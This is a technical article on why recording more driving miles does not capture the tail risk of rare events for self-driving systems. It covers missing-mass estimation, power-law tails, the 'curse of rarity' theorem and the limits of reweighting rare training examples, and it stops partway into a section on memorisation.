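# Rare events in data-driven driving: why more miles do not capture tail risk

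## What rare events are, and the two jobs driving data has to do

Data-driven driving means building a self-driving vehicle's software by fitting it to large records of driving instead of writing rules for its behaviour. The result is a driving model, a machine-learned model that perceives the road, predicts what other road users will do, or plans the vehicle's path. An automated driving system is all the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, including driving models, sensors, maps and conventional code. These systems already run robotaxi services and handle ordinary traffic well. They are weaker on rare events, such as a flooded underpass, which hardly appear in the records but account for much of the danger. Developers have mostly responded by recording more miles, and engineers disagree about how much this can help.

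### How a driving model learns from recorded driving

The plainest method is imitation. A car with cameras, and often radar and lidar (ranging by laser), records what its sensors picked up and what its human driver did. Engineers cut the record into short pieces, each of which pairs a scene with the path the driver took over the next few seconds. The model takes in the scene and puts out a path of its own. A formula called the loss scores how far that path lies from the human one, and an optimisation program then adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, so as to shrink the average:

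average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is a recorded scene, y is what the driver did, f is the model, L is the loss and n is the number of pieces. Xu, Cui and colleagues review this and other methods for training models that turn sensor input directly into driving actions in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026). They consider imitation a good way to start training a model because it teaches normal driving well, but they doubt that it can ensure safety by itself when conditions change. Models that only perceive the road learn similarly, from labels that people or other programs attach to the pedestrians, signs and vehicles in each image.

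Because the loss is an average, a scene that makes up one millionth of the records gets one millionth of the weight, unless engineers raise it. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting the movements of other road users, attributes a bias towards common, simple scenes to this kind of training.

Data "represent the world" when they come from the same probability distribution as the scenes the vehicle will later meet, so that clear roads, cyclists and roadworks appear in roughly their true proportions. Fleet data fall short of this because fleets drive where companies send them. Even in a perfectly representative sample, rare events would make up only a small share. *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a count of about 20 million scenarios from nuPlan, a public dataset for training planners.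 Most are simple, and only a small proportion are complex or rare.

### What can be missing from the records

Engineers call a troublesome rare situation an edge case, but they define the term differently. The British Standards Institution's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value within a driving situation, and a "corner case" as a rare combination of values. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, defines an edge case as anything that the training data lack or under-represent, whether or not people find it unusual. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones, where such clothing is common.

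For a learned system, the data-based definition is more useful because the model's errors depend on its data, not on what surprises people. Koopman also claims that any mistake not caused by an equipment fault shows, by definition, that the system met an edge case. This is harder to accept, because every such failure would count as a shortage of data before anyone had investigated it, including failures on things the model had seen thousands of times.

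Suppose that a fleet has recorded plenty of driving on dry days and plenty in the rain. Three different things can still be absent.

One kind of rare event is a condition that the fleet never recorded, such as a flooded road. Nothing in the data is close to it, so the model has no basis for a response, though it will still output a path. Another million miles in sun and ordinary rain would not help, and someone has to record or simulate floods instead.

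Another is a condition that lies between recorded ones. After rain stops, for example, a road may be damp but have no puddles, so neither the dry-road data nor the wet-road data covers it. A model may interpolate sensibly here, but its training doesn't guarantee that, and Koopman warns that it could arbitrarily treat the damp road as entirely dry or entirely wet. The gap is fairly easy to fill in this case, because damp roads are not hard to find once somebody thinks to look for them.

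Flooded and damp roads are both out-of-distribution for this fleet, meaning that its training data did not sample those conditions. A patch of spilled oil on a dry road is a tail event, meaning that it lies in the tail, or low-probability edge, of a distribution the fleet did sample, in this case dry-day driving. The fleet never came across one. Koopman compares this to trying to learn the payouts of the American Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a million tickets have only about one chance in 290 of including it, and a person who studied those tickets alone would conclude that no such prize existed.

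Neither the flood nor the oil patch appears in the dataset, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the world or of how the fleet gathered its data. The difference matters because more miles of the same kind of driving help with the oil patch, at a rate that depends on how rare it is, but do nothing for the flood.

Koopman and many others expect a heavy tail, in which there are so many different rare events that together they remain a large share of the total, although each is negligible. For example, ten thousand kinds of event, each occurring once in ten billion miles, would together occur once every million miles. If the tail held only a few kinds of event, collecting data for long enough would be sufficient.

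One reason to expect so many rare events is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Koopman's example involves a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, which any good driving dataset contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the vehicle should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". The two images can be nearly identical. High-visibility clothing and the place where the pole touches the ground are clues, but the construction site that would settle the matter may be around a corner. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give just over a million combinations, and a street scene has far more than twenty features.

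Developers can avoid some gaps by restricting the conditions in which a system drives. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a manufacturer designs a system and the authorities approve it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a United Nations regulation then in draft, lists what manufacturers must describe: geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

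An operational design domain describes where a vehicle may go, but a city can lie wholly inside that domain and still have streets, customs or weather missing from the vehicle's training data. Restricting the domain is a good way to avoid snow, but it is much less effective against spilled oil or a hand-held stop sign, because those occur on ordinary streets in ordinary weather and no one can define a domain in advance that excludes them.

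### Why frequency is not risk

The risk from an event is its frequency multiplied by its severity, and tail risk is the sum of those products over all tail events. At the level of human drivers, a fatal crash occurs about once in 100 million miles, a figure that Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, use to show how slowly such events accumulate. Set beside it a minor scrape that happens once in 100,000 miles. Let the scrape cost $2,000 and count a death as $10 million, both round numbers chosen for the example. Over 100 million miles:

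- scrapes: 1,000 × $2,000 = $2 million
- fatal crashes: 1 × $10 million = $10 million

Fatal crashes are a thousand times rarer than scrapes and carry five times the harm. A fleet with ten million recorded miles would have about a hundred scrapes to study and, most likely, no deaths, so it would have the most data on the crashes that do the least harm.

Rare events are also not always dangerous. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Hardly any dataset contains one, yet Olson thinks general-purpose vision software handles such sights fairly well and has much more trouble with human behaviour that calls for reasoning. Because a rare scene can be trivial to predict and a common one extremely hazardous, Rao and colleagues score each recorded movement separately for prediction error,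 collision risk and complexity of motion. Much writing on the "long tail" does not separate rarity from difficulty or danger, and Liu and Feng complain that the phrase has no clear definition. The number of unusual scenes in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much of the danger the dataset covers.

### Teaching and measuring

Developers need driving data both to train the model to respond correctly to each situation and to measure how often the finished system fails. People often quote a single mileage total as if it showed that the data is sufficient for both purposes.

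Teaching a system to handle a situation requires examples of that situation paired with the correct response. How often the situation occurs in the world does not matter for this purpose. If the staging is realistic, five hundred recordings of hand-held stop signs that a company staged in a car park over a week teach as much as five hundred that took its fleet years to collect.

Measuring safety requires knowing how often rare events happen. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines the task as estimating the probability that a safety measure falls below a chosen threshold under standard traffic conditions. One such measure is the shortest time-to-collision during a drive, where time-to-collision is roughly the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if both carried on as they were. The estimate is reliable only to the extent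 that the test conditions match real traffic.

These requirements conflict. Xu and colleagues propose ranking scenarios by a value score, a weighted sum of how dangerous a scenario is, how uncertain the model is about it due to lack of data, and how far it lies from the existing training set. If a company chose its training data by that score, its model would learn more per mile, but the company could no longer estimate a failure rate from the data because it had chosen the scenes for being abnormal. An unselected log keeps the true frequencies, but nearly all of it consists of scenes the model already handles.

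The same data also cannot do both jobs in turn. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply the pesticide paradox from software testing to automated driving: if engineers fix a system until it passes a set of tests, it is free of the faults those tests can find but may still have others that differ only slightly. Once engineers have used a recorded failure to correct the model, a clean result on that recording is no evidence about the failures that remain.

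So a mileage total can be large enough for one job and far too small for the other. Ten million miles in a city may include thousands of encounters with cyclists, which could well be enough to teach a model to pass them. At the human rate, the same distance would produce an average of 0.1 fatal crashes, so having none shows almost nothing about the fatality rate. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives a rule of thumb of driving three to ten times the interval between mishaps, or up to about a billion miles for an event that occurs once in 100 million. A billion miles might then give a rough overall fatality rate, but would probably include no example of a particular hazard that arises once in ten billion miles, and so no data for teaching a model to respond to it.

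### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that no amount of driving, collecting data and correcting failures will bring tail risk down to an acceptable level. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) gives an early, more tentative version, that a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing. If dangerous situations formed a fixed and finite list, a fleet that drove long enough would eventually meet every one of them. The strong form therefore requires that the list be too long for any feasible mileage, that the world keep adding to it, or that models keep failing on an event even after engineers have trained them on it. Koopman argues for all three in a later essay. He also concedes that the aim was never to catch every edge case, only enough of them that people would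 accept the remaining risk. He does not rule out reaching that point, but he thinks it is easily a decade away.

The weak form of the claim is that returns diminish so far that other methods become necessary. Xu and colleagues write that masses of low-value samples bring "rapidly diminishing marginal returns", but they infer this from the complexity of traffic and do not measure the rate. Tech Brew reports that Laura Major, who heads the robotaxi company Motional, has said that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Motional had built a tool to search for that 1%, so she had a reason to emphasize how much of the data is unhelpful. Her remark also leaves open whether the useful fraction would keep growing with the fleet.

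The opposing view is that enough varied data will cover the tail. Koopman describes this as the industry's founding theory, and it still has prominent supporters, including Elon Musk, who has said Tesla needs about ten billion miles. The best argument for it is that a model trained on sufficiently varied data may learn patterns that carry over to scenes absent from its training data. If so, counting unseen events overstates the danger. Olson goes further and says that a system able to reason about how people behave would need much less data, just as a sixteen-year-old needs only a few hours of instruction. He is describing what his company hopes to build, so his claim is not evidence that less data would be enough.

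Researchers can test how far learning carries over. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned dashcam videos of American roadworks into simulations and ran planning software in them. Three learned planners, trained on a million nuPlan scenarios, scored between 18 and 33 when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. A planner built on hand-written rules scored 53, and the human drivers' paths, replayed in the same scenes, scored above 90. A million scenarios of mostly ordinary driving had not prepared the learned planners for closed lanes and cones. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a reason to record more work zones, which supports the opposing view on the need for more variety but not on the need for more miles. Their dashcam collection has 35 hours of driving from 17 cities, while nuPlan has 1,282 hours from four.

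## How much risk stays unseen after a given number of miles

The value of extra miles depends on how many dangerous events a fleet has still not met, and elementary probability gives a way to estimate this. Suppose that an event happens at a rate of r per mile, independently from one mile to the next. The chance of getting through one mile without it is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through n miles without it is 1 − r multiplied by itself n times. For small r this is very nearly

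chance of never meeting the event = exp(−rn)

where exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x. The product rn is the average number of meetings to expect. A fleet that drives exactly the average interval between events (rn = 1) has a 37% chance of meeting none. At three times the interval the chance is 5%, and at ten times it is about one in 22,000.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a hypothetical test programme with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 billion simulated miles based on the recordings. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 90% chance of not occurring in the road tests and a 37% chance of not occurring in the recordings. The simulator doesn't help much with an event missing from the recordings unless somebody thinks of it. If there are ten different kinds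 of event, each this rare, the recordings will lack between three and four of them on average, and together the missing ones would occur about once every 27 million miles after launch. Koopman and Wagner conclude that a system could pass the whole programme without an incident and still miss a target of 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

In his 2018 slides, Koopman imagined two worlds where an automated driving system meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The short-list world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the long-list world has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A developer drives a billion miles in each world and repairs every fault that comes up. The arithmetic assumes that one sighting is enough for a repair, and that repairs work and cause no new faults.

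In the short-list world, rn is 10 for every kind, so the fleet meets each kind about ten times. The chance of missing a given kind is exp(−10), or about 0.005%. Even with 100 kinds, the chance of missing at least one is under half a percent.

In the long-list world, rn is 0.01 and exp(−0.01) is 0.99. The fleet has met about 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds of rare event, and the other 99,000 are as dangerous as before. After about a thousand repairs, the system meets a surprise once every 1.01 million miles instead of once every million.

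| Miles driven, with every fault repaired | Miles per remaining surprise, short-list world | Miles per remaining surprise, long-list world |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | practically none left | 1.1 million |
| 100 billion | practically none left | 2.7 million |
| 1 trillion | practically none left | 22 billion |

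(Both figures of 22 billion are averages over many imaginary fleets. In the short-list world, nearly all fleets would have no surprises left after a billion miles, and about one in 200 would still have one that occurs once per 100 million miles. In the long-list world, a typical fleet would still have four or five kinds left after a trillion miles, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.)

Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. In his example, though, enough driving would get past the ceiling. Surprises would be as rare, on average, after a trillion miles in the long-list world as after a billion miles in the short-list world. Koopman and Wagner write, more carefully, that a heavy tail might make it "economically infeasible" to discover enough of the unknown hazards.

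Koopman chose the numbers for illustration, and on his slide about the real world he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". To tell which of his two worlds the real one resembles, a developer has to know how often the same surprise recurs, because both worlds have the same total of one surprise per million miles. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a dataset of difficult scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports that only 0.03% of the driving data remained as long-tail scenarios after automatic filtering and manual review. That figure is also a total, so it doesn't show how often the same scenario recurs.

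### Estimating what a fleet has not met

Statisticians have a simple estimate based on exactly this. As Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, recount, Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The quantity it estimates is the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds that a sample does not contain. Here that means the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind the fleet has never met. The Good-Turing estimate is

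missing mass ≈ (number of kinds met exactly once) / (total number of sightings)

It works because the next sighting has almost the same chance of being new as the last one had. In a list of N sightings, the last one was new when it arrived if its kind appears nowhere else on the list, meaning the fleet has met that kind exactly once. If the sightings are in random order, each is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one was new is the number of kinds met once divided by N.

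A billion miles produce about 1,000 sightings in either of Koopman's worlds. In the long-list world, about 990 of these are of kinds the fleet has seen only once, which gives an estimated missing mass of 0.99. In the short-list world, the expected number of kinds seen once is 0.045, so the estimate averages 0.00005, and a single fleet would nearly always get exactly zero. Multiplying the missing mass by the surprise rate gives the rate per mile of surprises of kinds not yet seen, which is roughly the number of kinds seen once divided by the miles driven.

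After 100 million miles, a tenth of the distance that Koopman's developer drives, a developer could tell which world it was in and whether the remaining miles were worth driving. It would have had about a hundred surprises by then. In the short-list world these would include only about 63 different kinds, with many repeats, while in the long-list world there would be a 95% chance of no repeats. Ten million miles would probably not be enough, because the developer would have had only about ten surprises, which would probably all be different in either world.

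The method requires a company to keep counting a situation after repairing the fault it exposed. A repaired vehicle passes the same hazard without incident, so a log of failures alone would contain no repeats and make any world look like the long-list world. The estimate also assumes that sightings are independent. A flooded week can produce fifty reports of the same hazard. Such clusters leave fewer kinds of hazard seen only once, so the method underestimates the missing mass. The estimate covers only the conditions the fleet sampled, so it excludes anything out-of-distribution, such as floods for a fleet that drives only in dry weather.

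Companies need some check of this sort. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine specialists in testing automated driving, from nine companies in six countries, and found important gaps in the methods for deciding whether test evidence is comprehensive enough. The sample is small, and seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts, but it included people from several large vehicle manufacturers.

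### Tails between the two extremes

Real hazards probably differ in how rare they are, so it is more natural to assume that a few kinds are fairly common and the rest become steadily rarer. A power law has this shape. Under it, the probability of the kth most common kind is proportional to k^(−1/a), where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the tenth kind is a hundredth as likely as the first. With a = 0.9, it is about a thirteenth as likely, so the rarer kinds make up much more of the total probability.

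After n sightings, a fleet will have met most kinds whose probability is above about 1/n and missed most of those below it. Probability k^(−1/a) falls to about 1/n at rank n^a. The probabilities of all the kinds beyond that rank add up to the missing mass, which is proportional to n^(a−1). Sightings grow in proportion to miles, so n can stand for either.

The rigorous version comes from Samuel Karlin's theorem that the number of kinds met exactly once grows as n^a, apart from a factor that changes more slowly than any power of n. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) restates the theorem. Dividing by n, as the Good-Turing estimate does, gives n^(a−1) again. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys this theory.

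| a | Missing mass left after 100 times the miles | Increase in miles that cuts missing mass tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 25% | about 2,200 times |
| 0.9 | 63% | 10 billion times |

With a = 0.5, more driving is expensive but effective. With a = 0.9, a hundredfold increase in miles removes only 37% of the missing mass, and no fleet could drive enough to cut it tenfold. Every extra mile helps a little in both cases. Whether people call this "diminishing returns" or "impossible" depends mainly on a.

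A company that sorts its incidents by kind can estimate a from its own records. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, for a power law, the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of different kinds seen approaches a as the sample grows. In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 sightings of 500 kinds, 350 of which it has seen only once. Then a is about 0.7 and the missing mass about 0.35. A formula from the same paper predicts that doubling the miles would reveal about 310 more kinds, each a new problem for the developer to fix. The missing mass would fall only to about 0.28, so more than a quarter of surprises would still be of a kind not seen before.

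*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the known result that no method can estimate the missing mass reliably for every possible distribution when error is measured as the ratio of the estimate to the truth. The problem arises with light-tailed distributions, where the missing mass soon becomes tiny. In the short-list world, for example, a fleet with 1,000 sightings can get an estimate of zero or 0.001, but not 0.00005. This hardly matters for a safety decision, because all three numbers are small.

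For power laws, the Good-Turing estimate converges on the true missing mass, and Ayed and colleagues show that no other estimator can converge faster. Its relative error shrinks roughly as n^(−a/2), which is faster for heavier tails, where a is larger. A developer with a heavy tail can therefore find out fairly soon that it has one, although more driving will not reduce the unseen risk by much. The proof assumes that the power law continues indefinitely. Nobody can confirm that from a finite record, and if the list of hazards ran out, the missing mass would eventually fall much faster than the formula predicts.

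### Does the shape of the tail matter?

Liu and Feng attribute the difficulty to the rareness of safety-critical situations in an environment with a vast number of variables, and argue that whether the distribution has a long tail "is not essential". They define rarity in powers of ten, so if one data point in a million is safety-critical, the rarity is 6.

If each mile counts as one data point, both of Koopman's worlds have a rarity of exactly 6 on Liu and Feng's measure. But a billion miles of driving and repairing removes nearly all the risk in one world and barely changes it in the other. The shape of the tail therefore determines how much risk stays unseen, and the measure leaves it out.

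Their argument is stronger on how well a model learns from the events its data does contain. They prove that rare critical data make the training signal noisy, and this holds whether the critical events are of 100 kinds or 100,000. They are also right that a short list can be hard to deal with. In the short-list world, the fleet has about ten examples of each kind of surprise after a billion miles, and Koopman assumes that one is enough. If a repair took five, about 3% of surprises would still come from kinds with too few examples. That changes the short-list result only modestly, but a model that needed a thousand examples of each kind would have too few in both worlds.

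### What counts as one kind

All these calculations take the list of kinds of event as given. That is questionable for a learned system, because a model trained on a sofa in the road may also avoid a mattress. The sofa and the mattress then count as one kind, because fixing the system's response to one also fixes its response to the other.

Better generalisation could greatly reduce the remaining risk. Suppose the 100,000 surprises in the long-list world fall into families, and training on any member fixes the whole family. With families of 100, the share of surprises left after a billion miles drops from 99% to 37%. With families of 1,000, there are only 100 families, each of which turns up once per 100 million miles, as in the short-list world. Liu and Feng list better generalisation among their three proposed remedies, but a gain this large requires training on one situation to fix hundreds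 of others.

Objects that people regard as one kind can also be several kinds to a model. Koopman's slides give examples of perception software that missed a person standing next to a light pole and missed something else in front of a dark vehicle. For that software, pedestrians were at least two kinds, one of which it could not detect. A developer who counted all pedestrians as one kind would record thousands of sightings and no kind seen only once, and so would estimate the missing mass as zero.

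*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses data from wearable motion sensors to show how strongly the answer depends on the chosen categories. It measures the share of probability in states with fewer than some minimum number of examples. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised that to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of thinly covered states rose with each refinement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues again found about 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take the match as evidence that the method is general. The match is weak evidence, because each figure depends on how finely they divided the data and how few records they had. More usefully, they observe that merging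 states can only lower the estimate, so a coarse list of states gives a lower bound on what is missing.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for highway driving in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They trained a neural network to sort recorded traffic scenes into a chosen number of categories. They then treated completeness as a coupon collector's problem and used simulation to find how many scenes a dataset needs to include every category with a given probability. Finer categories describe traffic better, but a dataset needs more scenes to include them all.

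For Koopman's worlds, the coupon calculation gives about 760 million miles for a 95% chance of meeting everything on the short list and about 1.4 trillion for the long one. To allow for categories that nobody has met, Roßberg and colleagues add an imaginary one and assign it a probability. The amount of data required depends largely on that probability. If the imaginary category appears in one scene in a million, a 95% chance of catching it takes about three million scenes, by the exp(−rn) formula. A developer can use this method to calculate how much data a stated assumption requires, but not to test the assumption. Good-Turing has the advantage here because it estimates the unseen part from the repeats in the data.

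### Severity

Missing mass measures the frequency of unseen events but not their risk, because it does not account for how severe each event would be. ISO 21448, the main safety standard for hazards that arise without any equipment fault, also distinguishes frequency from risk, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each state's probability by a weight for its consequences. In principle a developer can estimate this too, by adding up the severities of the kinds met once, instead of counting them, and dividing by the total number of sightings. The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single case. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 kinds in the long-list world are fatal, at $10 million each, and the rest are $2,000 scrapes. The fatal kinds account for a third of all the harm. After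 a billion miles there is a 90% chance that the fleet has met none of them, in which case its estimate of the harm still to come would leave out that third.

### New hazards and growing fleets

Koopman argues that the world keeps adding hazards. Suppose that in the short-list world ten new kinds of surprise appear every year, each at the usual rate of one per 100 million miles, and the fleet drives 100 million miles a year. The fleet then takes about a year, on average, to encounter each new kind. At any time there are about ten kinds it has not yet encountered, and together they cause one surprise per 10 million miles. A billion miles driven in earlier years do not reduce this rate, because the new hazards did not exist then.

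A fleet ten times larger encounters each new kind of rare event ten times sooner, so it has a tenth as many surprises per mile. It still has about ten surprises a year, because it must encounter each kind once before anyone can fix the fault.

As a fleet grows, it also encounters rare events more often. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a year encounters a once-per-100-million-mile event every twenty years on average, and most of its engineers may never see one. At 500 million miles a year, the same event happens five times a year on average, even if the vehicle hasn't changed. Koopman attributes the recent run of reported robotaxi problems partly to this greater exposure.

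Finding and repairing faults lowers the rate of unfamiliar surprises per mile, but under a power law the rate does not fall fast enough to offset rapid fleet growth. If a fleet's mileage doubles every year, its accumulated experience also doubles, and the rate per mile changes by a factor of 2^(a−1). It falls by 29% for a = 0.5 and by 7% for a = 0.9. Because the fleet drives twice as many miles, the number of unfamiliar surprises per year still rises, by 41% for a = 0.5 and by 87% for a = 0.9. If the fleet stopped growing, the yearly number would start to fall.

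This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the extra miles come from the same distribution as the old ones. Fleets usually grow by entering new cities, whose local customs they have rarely or never recorded. Koopman's examples include the chairs people put out to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic just as the light changes.

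## Why models learn little from the rare events they do see

Most of the estimates so far assume that engineers can fix a system's response to a hazard after the fleet has encountered it once. That is plausible for hand-written code, where engineers can find the faulty rule and change it. But a driving model has to learn the response from recordings, and a handful of recordings among millions has very little effect on the model.

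Even a large error on a rare scene barely changes the average loss that training minimises. Suppose that one frame in a million shows a dangerous event, and that the model's loss on that frame is 100 times its loss on an ordinary one. The dangerous frame then contributes about 0.01% of the total loss. Halving the loss on that frame would lower the average by about 0.005%, half as much as a 0.01% reduction in the loss on ordinary frames would.

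The dangerous frame's share of the total loss rises as the model improves at ordinary driving. If the ordinary loss fell a thousandfold and the loss on the dangerous frame stayed the same, that frame would make up 9% of the total. The model can therefore still learn from rare events, but it tends to do so only after it has learned ordinary driving.

### The curse of rarity as a theorem

Liu and Feng published a formal version of the problem in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It concerns the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the average loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Computing the gradient from all the data at every step would take too long, so the optimisation program estimates it from a batch of n examples:

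estimated gradient = (1/n) × (g₁ + … + gₙ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient from the i-th example alone. The estimate is right on average but varies from batch to batch, and the theorem is about the size of that variance.

Let a fraction p of the examples be safety-critical and the rest normal. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that sets g to zero for every normal example and still divides by n. They assume that:

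- the gradients from normal examples cancel out on average, so that normal data teach the model nothing
- squared gradients are as large, on average, for critical examples as for normal ones

Under the first assumption, both estimates have the same average, m. For any one parameter, let M be the average of g² over all examples. Under the second assumption, the critical examples supply only a fraction p of M, which gives

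variance using all examples = (M − m²)/n

variance using critical examples only = (pM − m²)/n

Since p is less than 1, pM − m² is at most p(M − m²), so the usual estimate has at least 1/p times the variance of the critical-only estimate.

Liu and Feng write this factor as 10^r, where r = −log₁₀(p) is the rarity, and describe the growth as exponential. Because r is a logarithm, 10^r equals 1/p, the form they used in their 2022 preprint. The factor is therefore ten times larger for an event that is ten times rarer.

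As critical events get rarer, the average gradient m shrinks in proportion to their probability p, until the noise in the usual estimate hides it. The estimate's variance hardly changes if gradients keep the same size, although the paper describes it as getting noisier. If all the critical gradients have the same size and direction, m equals the noise after about 1/p² examples with the usual estimate, but after only about 1/p with the critical-only estimate. For a one-in-a-million event, that is about a trillion examples versus a million.

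The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together for a model that learns to drive by imitation. The assumption that the model learns nothing from normal data holds only after it has learned ordinary driving, because at the start of training it learns nearly everything from them. But Liu and Feng defend the other assumption, equal gradients, as most plausible at the start, when the parameters are still random. By the time the model has learned ordinary driving, its gradients are probably much larger on dangerous scenes than on normal ones. If they are 100 times larger, the factor for a one-in-a-million event drops from a million to about 100, and the number of examples drops from a trillion to about a hundred million.

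The assumptions fit Liu and Feng's own main example better. In that example, a model learns to steer the surrounding traffic in a safety test to provoke crashes, and uneventful driving contains almost no information about how to do that. Liu and Feng say neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice. For a driving model, the theorem is right about the direction of the effect, but 10^r probably overstates its size.

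Throwing away the normal data would reduce the noise, but it would not add any critical examples. A billion scenes contain about a thousand one-in-a-million events, and after filtering the model still has only that thousand. Somebody also has to decide which scenes are critical. Liu and Feng warn in the preprint that crashes alone may not be enough, because a model also needs near-misses to learn what a successful response looks like. They also warn that much of the recording before a crash may be uneventful. Their dense reinforcement learning method applies this kind of filtering to simulated safety tests.

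### Giving rare examples more weight

The usual remedies keep the normal data and give the rare data more influence. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that is larger for rarer classes, often the inverse of the class's frequency. Oversampling shows the model rare examples more often, which has the same effect on average.

Both have a long record with moderately unbalanced data, but Liu and Feng argue that driving is far outside that range. They write that the imbalance ratio, the number of common examples for each rare one, often exceeds a million in safety-critical perception, while existing methods can usually handle ratios below a thousand. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different units. For the higher one, they cite a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of how many miles it would take to demonstrate reliability, which uses crashes and deaths per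 mile. The lower one comes from a survey of machine-learning datasets, where the unit is a labelled example. Still, the gap is a thousandfold, large enough to allow for a good deal of mismatch.

Suppose ten out of ten million scenes show a pedestrian lying in the road. Giving those ten as much influence in training as all the others means showing the model each one about a million times. The model can then reduce its loss on them to nearly zero by using any detail that distinguishes them, such as a particular parked van or a wet road that happens to appear in seven of them. Such a model has overfitted, because it gets those ten scenes right without having learned to recognise a person on the ground. *FairDropout* (2025) gives evidence of this in image classification, with blond men as the rare group in one dataset. Networks did much better on the rare group's training images than on new images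 of the same group. Changing the network's answer on a rare example also required altering fewer neurons than on a common one, a sign that the network had memorised the example instead of learning a general pattern.

Another limitation is that reweighting may not change what a large network has learned by the end of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the two rare ones apart. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. But a network with enough parameters eventually fits every training example with or without reweighting, and once the loss on an example is zero, multiplying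 it by a weight has no effect.

In their simplified mathematical model, learning to tell rare classes apart takes longer than learning to tell common ones apart, by a factor that grows as the square root of the imbalance ratio. It takes about three times as long at their ratio of 10, and would take a thousand times as long at a ratio of a million if the formula held that far beyond what they tested.

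*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that only two methods have raised accuracy on rare classes in models with more parameters than training examples. One is a cost-sensitive support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes further from the rare examples. The other is downsampling, which discards common examples until the classes balance. If ten scenes out of ten million contained a pedestrian, downsampling would leave twenty scenes for training.

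Results on driving data are more encouraging, but they involve a much milder imbalance between common and rare cases. Rao and colleagues combined several techniques for predicting the movements of road users and cut the error on the hardest 1% of movements by up to 28.8% compared with earlier methods. Their accuracy on ordinary movements remained competitive, whereas earlier attempts to improve on the hardest cases had often reduced it. The hardest 1% is still ten thousand times as common as a one-in-a-million event, and a dataset of ordinary size contains enough examples to learn from.

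### Memorising a single example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model cannot do well on long-tailed data without memorising some training examples. He treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different bird species photographed from different angles, and assumes that a model often cannot handle a subpopulation until it has seen a member of it.

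In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, more of its members will probably turn up, and memorising the example will help to reduce errors on them. If it is so rare that it will practically never recur, memorising the example gains nothing. A learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so to make the fewest errors on average it has to memorise both, along with some mislabelled examples.

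Feldman's definition of memorisation compares two training runs:

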